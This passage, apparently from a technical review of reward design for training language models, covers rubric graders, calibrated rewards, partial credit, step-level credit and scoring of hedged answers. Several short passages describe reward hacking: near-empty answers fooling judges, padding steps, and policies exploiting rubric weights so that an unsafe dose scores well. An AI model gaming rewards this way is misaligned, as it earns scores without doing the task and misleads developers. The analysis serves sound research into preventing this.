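The first two tests measure how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's chat answers to a reference model's. With verdict probabilities, the generative grader did only slightly better than the single-number model on chat, and slightly worse on mathematics. Rankings improved all three results. The extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because with smaller graders and equal numbers of queries, averaging the verdict probabilities gave 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, while ranking within the group gave 36.4%.

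Rankings within a group only loosely preserve the size of the differences between completions, although Wang and colleagues say that rankings do preserve it. A strict ranking of eight completions always gives them from zero wins for the worst to seven for the best, whether they are nearly equal or far apart. Comparing completions with anchors can capture the difference, since eight nearly equal completions will tend to beat the same anchors and get the same reward. This may be partly why anchors usually worked a little better, although Wang and colleagues credit their stability. A single-number model's scores could also be turned into ranks, but the comparison doesn't include such a run, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a generative grader.

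Contests can also produce cycles. Suppose the grader votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by seven to one, B to C by six to two, and C to A by five to three. No ranking agrees with all three majorities. Wang and colleagues' program accepts results in order, starting with the most decisive, and discards any that would complete a cycle. Here it discards the five-to-three vote and ranks A first, B second and C third. With the 8-billion-parameter grader, this step added 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.

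At the sizes in the table, comparing eight completions with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the completions with each other takes only 28. The shorter training time in the table therefore probably reflects the implementation. With 64 completions, eight anchors would reduce the number of comparisons from 2,016 to 512. Preparing the anchors took about an hour on 16 graphics processors.

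### How to write a rubric

A developer can let the grader decide what counts as good, give it one general list of criteria, or write a rubric for each prompt. For the Mars prompt, a rubric might require the completion to name both Phobos and Deimos, give 1877 as the year of their discovery, and avoid false claims about the discovery. The grader marks each item as met or not met, and a program combines the marks into a reward using the items' weights.

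Item-by-item marks contain more information than a preference between two completions. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the marks show which completion the rubric favours, but a preference doesn't show which criteria either one met.

Guides to writing rubrics agree that each item should test one thing. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, also requires items to test for explanations and actions. For example, an item should check whether the completion proposes a way to reduce a risk, because mentioning the risk is easier. If one insight separates right answers from wrong ones, the item for it must be mandatory. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has a language model write the items and tells it not to reward length or polish unless the prompt asks for them. The model must also not include a guessed answer to a factual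 question, since a wrong guess would make the rubric penalise correct completions.

Rubrics usually describe a good answer better than they describe the ways an answer can go wrong. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric item worth 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A completion that mentions this gets the points even if the rest is false or padded. To address this, the paper's method compares pairs of completions during training and adds rubric items for the errors and merits that appear. This is similar to collecting fresh comparisons for a reward model, and it depends on whether the model that writes the new items detects the error.

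A grader can also write its own rubric. The grader in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes criteria and then picks the better of two completions. During training, it learns from a copy of itself that is also given criteria from an expert, each labelled with the completion that criterion favours, and uses them to reach its verdict.

Rubrics are useful even where a program can check the final answer, because faulty reasoning can still produce a correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps an answer check would miss. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a rubric-based grader helped choose training examples for software agents, and agents trained on those examples did better on new tasks. The grader had to verify well but didn't need expert-level skill. Writing the rubrics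 remained difficult and largely manual.

### Rubrics as rewards in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested whether language models can write the rubrics. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, each with a reference answer. OpenAI models turned each reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

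One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric gives most weight to applying the formula and recommending the smaller dose, and less to explaining why the first dose should be partial.

The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps with GPT-4o mini as the grader. In one version, the grader checked each rubric item separately and a program added up the weights. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, although separate marks make it easier to see why a completion lost points. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as accuracy and concision, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

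The best rubric method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria from physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both are relative gains over ratings made without a rubric or reference answer. The advantage over a grader that saw the reference answer was small. GPT-4o mini graded both the training completions and the HealthBench test, so some of the gain there may come from learning that grader's preferences. The GPQA-Diamond result hardly depends on the grader because the questions have known answers.

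A smaller experiment trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating without a reference | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9 |

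Much of the improvement comes from the reference answer. Without it, the rubric was only 0.3 points ahead of a plain rating that used a reference, which is too little to support the paper's claim of a significant lead. When a language model had the reference answer, its rubrics worked about as well as the physicians'. Removing the importance labels or the pitfalls didn't hurt performance. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the generated pitfalls were too vague to be useful, because writing good ones requires anticipating the policy's mistakes.

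Rubrics helped most with the weakest grader, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Policies trained on its grades scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%, so the benefit doesn't follow a simple trend with grader size.

Errors in the source material carry over into the rubrics. One published chemistry example is a question about how "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The generated rubric awards 4 points for explaining the effect of immulcifiers, so a completion that questioned the word could score lower than one that repeated it.

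### Practice at DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek-GRM, a generative grader that DeepSeek published in 2025, writes principles suited to the prompt, criticises the completions in light of them, and gives scores. It can repeat this several times and vote, with a second model rating the judgments to guide the vote. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) gives an example where this grader avoided a bias that affected DeepSeek's single-number model. It also gives an example where the grader couldn't judge a claim about real-time data, and notes that the grader may not weight its principles properly.

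*DeepSeek-V4* uses the policy as its own grader and also trains it to grade by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says that a small, diverse set of human annotations is enough for this. The grader can use everything the policy has learned, but it also has the same mistakes. If the policy has learned that the moons of Mars were discovered in 1867 instead of 1877, it may mark 1867 correct in its own completions.

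Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, also grades itself, by comparing its completions in pairs. Its criteria include general ones such as clarity, rules against known tricks such as opening with praise for the question, and items that people wrote for particular instructions. Moonshot kept training the grader on completions to prompts with checkable answers, so that its grading would keep up as the policy changed. The company acknowledged that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rules discourage disclaimers and favour a single clear answer.

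*Kimi K3* (2026) introduced Kimi K2's successor, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes Kimi K3's grader as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks completions in a pairwise tournament. It also notes that none of the reports on DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 states whether the grader's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often its verdicts are right.

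### Order effects and near-empty answers

A grader's verdict can depend on the order in which the options appear. If it prefers completion X with probability 0.7 when X comes first and 0.4 when X comes second, averaging the two gives 0.55, but this requires twice as many grader calls. Wang and colleagues instead assigned the positions at random, which prevents a systematic advantage over many comparisons but leaves the error in each one. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that, without averaging over orders, the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter judge whose verdicts they read from token probabilities fell by 5.4 points on one benchmark and 8.8 on RM-Bench.

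Graders also sometimes mark a nearly empty completion correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier work in which a single token could fool a language-model judge. Few policies write such completions at first, but reinforcement learning would quickly make them common if they earned full reward. A rule that rejects completions without a final answer would catch the crudest cases.

### A reward that is a calibrated probability

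Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the grader they tested. They wanted the grader to work without a reference answer and give a reward that matches the probability that an answer is correct. About 80% of the completions it scores at 0.8 should then be correct.

The grader has 26.1 billion parameters and starts from a Qwen3.8 model. It reads a question in words, such as whether the final answer to a problem is correct, along with a list of possible replies. A trained output layer then gives a probability for each reply in a single pass, so the grader generates no text. A program asks the question with the replies in both orders and averages the results. It then adjusts the average probability p with the formula

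r = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where σ is the logistic function. The constants a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 came from 1,024 labelled answers by four other language models, and stayed fixed during training. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The paper advertises calibration with about a hundred labels, which was enough in tests on fixed data, but the training runs used the full 1,024.

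The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It trained for 100 steps on competition mathematics, with eight completions to each of 32 problems per step, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Every run used the same settings except for the reward. One control rewarded completions at random, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Another used the answer key. A third used the same underlying Qwen3.8 model, question and adjustment procedure, but read the verdict from ordinary token probabilities. Accuracy, in percent, was:

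| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Token probabilities | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Calibrated grader | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

On MATH500, the calibrated grader raised accuracy by 4.65 points, 4.0 more than random rewards did, and matched rewards based on the answer key. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. The grader's 1.3-point lead over token probabilities could be due to chance (95% interval: −0.5 to 3.1). The AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so differences on them are even less reliable.

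Because the program also recorded whether each completion was correct, Agnihotri and Kapoor could measure calibration on-policy, which earlier studies had not done. Calibration error is the gap between the mean reward and the share of correct answers, averaged over ten bands of completions grouped by reward. Over the 25,600 completions in each run, the error was 0.074 for the calibrated grader and 0.141 for token probabilities. The calibrated grader's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of the policy exploiting it. However, the runs lasted only a hundred steps, and overoptimisation might appear later.

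The better-calibrated reward could improve the ranking in only 43% of groups, because in the other 57% the eight completions were all right or all wrong. In groups with a single correct completion, the calibrated grader ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for token probabilities.

These results come from one run per reward, with one small policy and only mathematics. The grader has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy and can probably solve many of the problems itself, in which case it partly recreates the answer key. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems the grader can't solve, where developers most need a substitute for the key. Agnihotri and Kapoor also haven't yet trained a policy with a single-number reward model or a grader that writes out its reasoning. On fixed data, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model was worse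 at telling correct answers from wrong ones overall, but better on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, whose pairs resemble its training data.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

In a second experiment, the policy trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. An answer key often gives no signal on such problems, because every completion in the group gets 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore asked the grader which step of a solution contained the first error, and calculated the expected share of steps before it. They combined this share, s, with the probability r that the final answer was correct:

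reward = r + (1 − r) · 0.5 · s

A solution with a 10% chance of being correct and 60% of its steps before the first error gets a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.37. To check that the flagged steps were real errors, the team had the starting policy resume 800 failed solutions at different points. The policy reached the right answer 13.3% of the time from just before the flagged step and 6.9% of the time from just after it. For randomly chosen steps, the two rates were almost the same.

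Training with this reward raised MATH500 accuracy from 72.2% to 74.1%. Training with the answer key alone reached 75.3%, and adding credit for the steps in failed solutions reached 75.7%. The differences between the three trained policies were within the noise.

The grader had become overconfident. It gave completions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and its calibration error rose to 0.11. With credit for steps included, wrong completions received 0.41 on average and correct ones 0.73, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 0 and 1. A change in the mix of answers probably explains part of the overconfidence. About 36% of the answers used to set the two constants were correct, so the adjustment suited an easier set of problems.

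The grader was similarly overconfident on fixed data from other subjects. When its unadjusted probability was above 0.9, the answer was correct 87% to 94% of the time in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, but only 74% of the time in code and 76% in graduate-level science. A grader that reads code without running it can easily miss an unusual input that makes the program fail. Refitting the two constants on 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error for code from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor also propose refitting them for hard mathematics, but have not yet tried this in training.

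## How much reward a partly correct answer should get

The Mars completion with the wrong year names both moons correctly but dates their discovery ten years too early. A reward of 0 would give it the same score as the answer about Io and Europa, while a reward of 0.5 may lead the policy to write it more often. Partial credit is any reward between that of a wrong answer and that of a fully correct one. How much partial credit is sensible depends partly on how bad the mistake is and partly on what else the policy writes for the same prompt.

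### Two groups of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight completions to a hard prompt, four partly right and four wrong. If fully correct completions get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, all eight get 0. Each completion's advantage (its reward minus the average) is then also 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If partly right completions get 0.5 instead, the average is 0.25, so the partly right completions have an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong ones −0.25. The policy then shifts towards the partly right completions.

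Now suppose the group has one fully right completion, four partly right and three wrong:

| Completions | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Reward with partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fully right | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 4 partly right | 0 | −0.125 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.375 |

With partial credit, the partly right completions still have a positive advantage. The advantages of the four add up to +0.5, almost as much as the fully right completion's. If all four give the wrong year, 1867, the update makes that mistake more likely.

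A partly right completion has a positive advantage when its credit exceeds a threshold, which is the share of fully right completions among those that are either fully right or wrong. Here the threshold is one in four, so a credit of 0.2 would give partly right completions a negative advantage and a credit of 0.3 would give them a positive one. If the policy improves until four completions are fully right, three partly right and one wrong, the threshold rises to 0.8, and a credit of 0.5 gives an advantage of −0.19. Partial credit therefore causes trouble when fully right completions stay rare, but the problem corrects itself if they become common enough to raise the threshold above the credit.

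GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a very small credit is not a safe compromise. In the group with no fully right completion, credits of 0.01 and 0.5 both produce advantages of +0.94 for the partly right completions and −0.94 for the wrong ones. Under GRPO, the amount of credit matters only in groups that contain fully right, partly right and wrong completions.

### How training stalls on a mediocre completion

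Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre completion can delay training for a very long time. Their argument starts from the rate at which a completion's logit changes. If the completions have unrelated features, training on one doesn't change the logits of the others, and each logit changes at a rate equal to the completion's probability times its advantage.

In one simulation, the best completion has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre completion has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 50%. Three bad completions, each with a reward of −1, share the other 45%. The average reward is 0, so the best completion has an advantage of 1 and the mediocre one has an advantage of 0.8. But the best completion's logit rises at a rate of only 0.05, while the mediocre completion's rises at 0.40. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the best completion becomes less probable at first.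 Once the mediocre completion has almost all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8 and nearly every sample has an advantage close to 0. The best completion still has a positive advantage, but it is now so rare that progress almost stops.

If the mediocre completion gets −1 instead, the average reward falls to −0.9. The best completion's advantage is then 1.9 and the mediocre one's is −0.1, so the best completion gains probability from the first step. The mediocre completion's true reward in this example is 0.8, so training is faster with an incorrect reward. Reward variance at the start is higher with the true reward, so low initial variance doesn't explain the slower training. That variance collapses later, as the policy settles on one completion.

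The theorem compares these two rewards, assuming a single prompt, exact gradients and unrelated features. Let p be the best completion's starting probability. The time needed to get close to the maximum reward is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) if the mediocre completion gets its true reward, and at most proportional to p^(−1) if it gets the lowest reward. As p shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit.

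This result is weaker than it may sound. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows only as p^(−1/13), so making the best completion 1,000 times rarer multiplies that guaranteed ratio by about 1.7. Both times also grow as p shrinks, so a rare completion is slow to find even without partial credit. The theorem assumes that the bad completions start with at most 10% of the probability and the best one with less than 1.4%, so the policy must write the mediocre completion at least 88% of the time from the start. The simulations, where the mediocre completion starts at 50%, suggest that the trap also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

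The assumption of unrelated features matters a lot for the Mars prompt. Shang and colleagues show that if the features of the mediocre and best completions point in opposing directions, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best one. If the features are similar, raising the probability of the mediocre completion also raises that of the best one, and if they are extremely similar, partial credit may be necessary. The wrong-year and fully correct completions share every word up to the year, so rewarding the wrong-year one helps a policy that hasn't yet learned to name Phobos and Deimos. Once the policy names them reliably, the only remaining choice is between "1867" and "1877", and the same credit probably does harm.

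### One easy constraint and one hard one

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on real language models. They added the same two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 chat prompts. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint that the completion met, and the other gave 1 only if it met both. A program checked the constraints, so errors in a learned reward could not affect the results. They trained three small models with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 completions per prompt from Qwen3-1.7B, 64 from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 32 from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo.

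If the policy met both constraints about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well. If one constraint was noticeably easier, partial credit could teach the policy only that one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. This happened with all three models. The group calculation suggests that learning stops under partial credit because, once every completion meets the easier constraint and none meets the harder one, they all earn 0.5 and have zero advantage.

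However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the main Qwen experiment, it taught both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether the policy happened to write enough fully correct completions. A developer who could do only one run would have to choose between a policy that meets one constraint and a policy that is about equally likely to meet both or neither.

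Partial credit did better with some other pairs of constraints. The policy learned both constraints quickly with it, even though one was much easier at the start. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed on these pairs, often because the policy almost never met both constraints at first. The team chose pairs to illustrate each kind of behaviour, so the experiments don't show which is more common.

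They also cite work by Sun and colleagues on policies that almost never succeed at first. Starting with partial credit and later switching to an all-or-nothing reward worked better for these policies than an all-or-nothing reward throughout. This fits the two groups of eight, since partial credit helps most before any completion is fully right and harms most when a few are. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that change with the prompt and the stage of training. A simple version would give partial credit only in groups without a fully right completion, but they haven't tested this.

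### Graded and all-or-nothing rewards compared

Three other teams have trained the same model with both kinds of reward. Their main measures of success, in percent, were:

| Task | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out tasks in simulated apps | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Translating and solving mathematics problems | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| Answering questions with search and code | 48.2 | 48.0 |

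The app tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications and hidden unit tests check the result. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 90 of these tasks, with 32 attempts per task in each update. The graded reward, which was the fraction of unit tests passed, did worse by 1.8 points, or about three of the 168 test tasks. Each reward had only one training run, so the difference may be due to chance.

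Pu and colleagues argue that partial credit makes up for having too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success in a group is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Cutting the group from 32 to 8 lowered the final result by 16.4 points, though it also reduced the total number of attempts. This supports using larger groups, but the team didn't test partial credit with small groups, where it should help most if their explanation is right. Larger groups also become impractical for very hard tasks. At a success rate of one in 1,000, a group needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

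The same team later used a mild form of partial credit for software repair, where it could make only 16 attempts. A patch that failed the tests earned 0, while an attempt that produced no usable patch earned −0.2.

In the translation experiment in *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model translated English mathematics problems into another language, then solved each translation six times, reasoning in English. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if at least one of the six answers was correct. The graded reward was 1 if accuracy on the translation was less than 0.2 below accuracy on the original problem, 0.5 if it was lower but still above zero, and 0 if no answer was correct.

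The graded reward uses more information, but Liu and colleagues think that much of it was noise, because six answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose a translation is perfect and the model solves the problem half the time in either language. Nearly one time in five, the model would by chance get at least two fewer correct answers on the translation, which would then earn 0.5 or less. The measured difference of 0.6 points is also small enough that it could be noise.

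The third comparison, in *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026), used a 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search tool and Python. The all-or-nothing reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and the graded reward was token F1, which measures how many words the answer and the reference share. If the reference is "Phobos and Deimos, 1877", then "Phobos and Deimos, 1867" scores 0.75 because three of its four words match. "Io and Europa, 1610" scores 0.25 because only "and" matches.

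Although the averages over five benchmarks were almost equal, token F1 improved results on factual questions, from 40.4% to 41.6% on one benchmark and from 21.1% to 22.9% on a harder one. It worsened results on school arithmetic and financial tables, where an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still have a wrong digit. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with a standard learned score for translations. It gave 0.872 to a translation that changed "parallelogram" to "quadrilateral", which made it a different mathematics problem, and 0.831 to the correct translation.

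In all three experiments, the policies already produced some fully correct results, so the all-or-nothing reward had something to reinforce. Partial credit seems to matter little under those conditions. The experiments provide much less evidence about prompts where every attempt fails.

For those prompts, a developer can also change how the policy finds answers without changing the reward. When all six of the model's answers to a problem in a language such as Korean were wrong, Liu and colleagues gave it roughly the first 200 tokens of one of its own correct English solutions and had it try again. This produced at least one correct answer for 70% to 80% of such problems. Adding these hints to a simpler version of their method raised the share of answers that were correct and in the right language from 44.1% to 46.5%, with no hints during testing. The hints only work if the model can already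 solve the problem in some other way.

### Credit for each step of reasoning

A developer can score each step of a partly correct solution instead of giving the whole solution one score. A process reward model does this, often by estimating the probability that each step is correct. Its training labels can come from people who mark the steps, or from a program that continues the solution several times from each step and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer.

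The step scores must be combined into a single reward, and the obvious ways of doing this all have problems. Suppose a solution has five steps and one is wrong. The sum of the step scores is 4 and the average is 0.8. If the policy adds five correct but trivial steps, such as restating the question, the sum rises to 9 and the average to 0.9. Counting only the share of steps before the first error, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did, still rewards a long, safe introduction. Using the lowest step score removes the benefit of padding, but a single mistake by the process reward model can then give a correct solution a low reward. If the model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, about a third of correct 20-step solutions will contain a rejected step.

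Padding earns nothing if each step's credit is the change it makes to the predicted final reward. In principle, PPO assigns credit this way using its value function. Kumar and colleagues applied the idea to larger pieces of text. They divided each attempt at the points where the model ran code, noted what it had learned from the output, or gave its answer. A critic network predicted the chance of success at each point. They trained it only on whether final answers were right, so nobody had to label the steps.

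Suppose the prediction is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.7 after a good search. The model then leaves the key fact out of its notes, and the prediction falls to 0.4. Finally, it gives a wrong answer, which is worth 0. The search gets +0.4, the notes −0.3 and the answer −0.4. The total is −0.3, the final reward minus the first prediction, and it would be the same for any other wrong answer to that question. The method therefore divides credit among the steps of an attempt without rewarding a wrong answer for being partly right.

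With this kind of credit, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% on the five benchmarks. When Kumar and colleagues compared each prediction with the final outcome instead of the next prediction, the average fell to 40.9%. Dividing the text into steps at random places gave 42.2%, so it matters where one step ends and the next begins.

The critic is the weak point. An annotator checked 300 searches by a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model and found that 261 had retrieved the needed fact. When the notes kept the fact, the critic's prediction rose 79% of the time, and when they lost it, the prediction fell 72% of the time, so the prediction didn't move in the right direction in roughly a quarter of these cases. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 39.8% when its critic wasn't trained separately before reinforcement learning began.

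### Credit for each factual claim

A grader can score a long factual answer by splitting it into claims and checking each one against reference material. The simplest reward is precision, the share of claims that are true.

Rewarding precision alone favours short answers. If the policy writes a biography with 20 claims and 16 are true, the precision is 0.8. A version with only the three safest claims has a precision of 1, so training will tend to shorten the answer. On the Mars prompt, "The moons of Mars are Phobos and Deimos" gets full marks without mentioning the year, and so does "Phobos is a moon of Mars".

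Subtracting the number of false claims from the number of true ones gives the full biography a score of 12 and the short one a score of 3. But it also rewards padding, since adding ten obvious facts to the full biography raises its score to 22. To discourage both omissions and padding, the grader needs a list of the facts that belong in the answer, and for most open-ended prompts somebody has to write that list first.

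The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into claims. If the grader counts one claim for each moon and one for the year, the wrong-year completion has three claims and a precision of 0.67. If the grader counts each moon's discovery year separately, the same completion has four claims, two of them false, and a precision of 0.5. A simple count also treats all errors alike, so in medical advice a wrong drug dose lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong date for the drug's approval.

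### Adding up the items of a rubric

Rubric weights are meant to solve that last problem by making important items count for more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula as

reward = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Items that describe something to avoid have negative weights, and a program limits the result to between 0 and 1.

When a rubric adds up points, easy items can make up for a missed essential one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for a safe dose and 1 point for each of ten easier items, such as a clear layout. An answer with an unsafe dose that meets all ten easier items gets 10/15, or 0.67, while one with a safe dose that meets only four of them gets 9/15, or 0.60. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit this, even though the grader may have marked every item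 correctly.

Raising the weight of the essential item to 11 would put every safe answer ahead of every unsafe one. But the best unsafe answer would still earn 10/21, or 0.48, and in a group of completions with no safe answers, training would still make the highest-scoring unsafe one more likely. Another option is to give points for a set of items only if the completion meets all of them. That stops easy items from compensating for essential ones in the same set, but it makes the set a small all-or-nothing reward, which provides no signal until some completion meets every item.

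*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that simple addition also ignores how the items depend on each other. Suppose one item requires the names of the moons and another requires the year 1877. The answer "Io and Europa, discovered in 1877" earns credit for the year, although those moons were not discovered that year. The paper's method builds a graph of the dependencies, uses it to estimate the probability that each item really holds, and weights the items by those probabilities.

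In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) borrow a method used to analyze exams. A network takes each rubric criterion and predicts how hard it is to meet and how sharply it separates good completions from poor ones. A program then infers a completion's overall quality from which criteria it met and missed. This method improved results on the hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science by 2.8 to 5.6 points over GRPO.

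*用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (科技行者, 2026), a Chinese article about the method, compares two answers that each meet four of five items and so get 0.80 under simple addition. The answer that misses only the hardest item gets an inferred quality of +1.00, and the one that misses only the easiest gets +1.61. Scoring the second answer higher makes sense if all five items measure the same underlying skill, as the method assumes. It could be dangerous if the easiest item is a basic safety warning, because an item can be easy to meet and still be the most important one.

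### Why comparisons don't settle the amount

Human comparisons are an unreliable way to set the reward for a partly correct answer, although they don't require labellers to choose a number. Suppose labellers prefer the fully correct Mars completion to the one with the wrong year, and prefer that one to the completion naming Io and Europa. They have given only a ranking, and if the best completion gets 1 and the worst gets 0, any reward in between for the wrong-year completion fits it.

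A Bradley-Terry reward model gives a partly correct completion a definite score because it uses how often labellers agree, as well as which completion they prefer. Suppose 95% of labellers prefer a completion with the wrong year to a confidently wrong one. The gap between the two scores is then 2.94. If many labellers don't check the year, perhaps only 60% will prefer the fully correct completion to the wrong-year one, which gives a gap of 0.41. The scores have no fixed zero, but a developer can rescale them so that the confidently wrong completion gets 0 and the fully correct one gets 1. The wrong-year completion then gets 0.88. If the labellers look up the date and 99% prefer the fully correct completion, the gap between it and the wrong-year one grows to 4.60. The wrong-year completion then gets only 0.39, although its mistake is no more serious, because the labellers were more careful.

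Because training maximises the average reward, the amount of partial credit has an exact meaning. With a credit of 0.5, a policy that always gives the wrong year earns the same average reward as one that is fully correct half the time and answers Io and Europa the other half. Labellers could say which policy they prefer, but a developer can't learn this from their choices between two completions. Their preference would also depend on how the answer will be used. The wrong-year completion might be worth 0.9 to someone who only wants the moons' names and 0.1 to someone compiling a timeline of astronomy.

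## How to reward hedged answers and "I don't know"

The first scoring of the Mars completions gave the hedged answer full credit and gave "I don't know" a 0, the same as a wrong answer. To discourage guessing, a developer has to score a wrong answer lower than "I don't know". The developer must also decide how much a hedge should reduce the penalty for being wrong and the reward for being right.

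### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected reward of

p − L · (1 − p)

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, "I don't know" gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −L, guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the chance of being correct exceeds L/(1 + L). If L is 0, any guess with some chance of being correct is worth making. The break-even chance is 50% at L = 1, 80% at L = 4 and 90% at L = 9. Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the break-even chance, so rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 create the same incentive as 1, 0 and −1.

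Now let a hedged answer earn a if it is right and −b if it is wrong, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and L. Comparing expected rewards gives two conditions on the odds, p/(1 − p):

hedging beats "I don't know" if the odds exceed b/a

a plain answer beats hedging if the odds exceed (L − b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.5, b = 1 and L = 4, these odds are 2 and 6, so hedging is best when the chance of being right is between 67% and 86%. The expected rewards at three points are:

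| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |

Such a range exists only if b is less than a · L. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, for example, hedging halves both the reward and the penalty, so it also halves the expected gain or loss. If answering has an expected gain, a plain answer earns more than a hedged one, and if it has an expected loss, "I don't know" loses less.

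Whether a hedge should be scored more generously than that depends on what readers do with it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's answer. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. If looking it up is worth the same to them as hearing "I don't know", a hedged answer gains or loses a tenth as much as a plain one, so a is 0.1, b is 0.1 · L, and hedging is never best. A hedged answer is worth more if the guess is useful, for example because it gives the reader a name to check.

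### What comparisons leave open

Most people would probably rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, "I don't know", a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. This ranking doesn't determine how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Suppose a plain right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a plain wrong answer scores −L. The ranking fits both L = 0.01, which makes a plain answer worth giving if it has about a 1% chance of being right, and L = 99, which requires a 99% chance.

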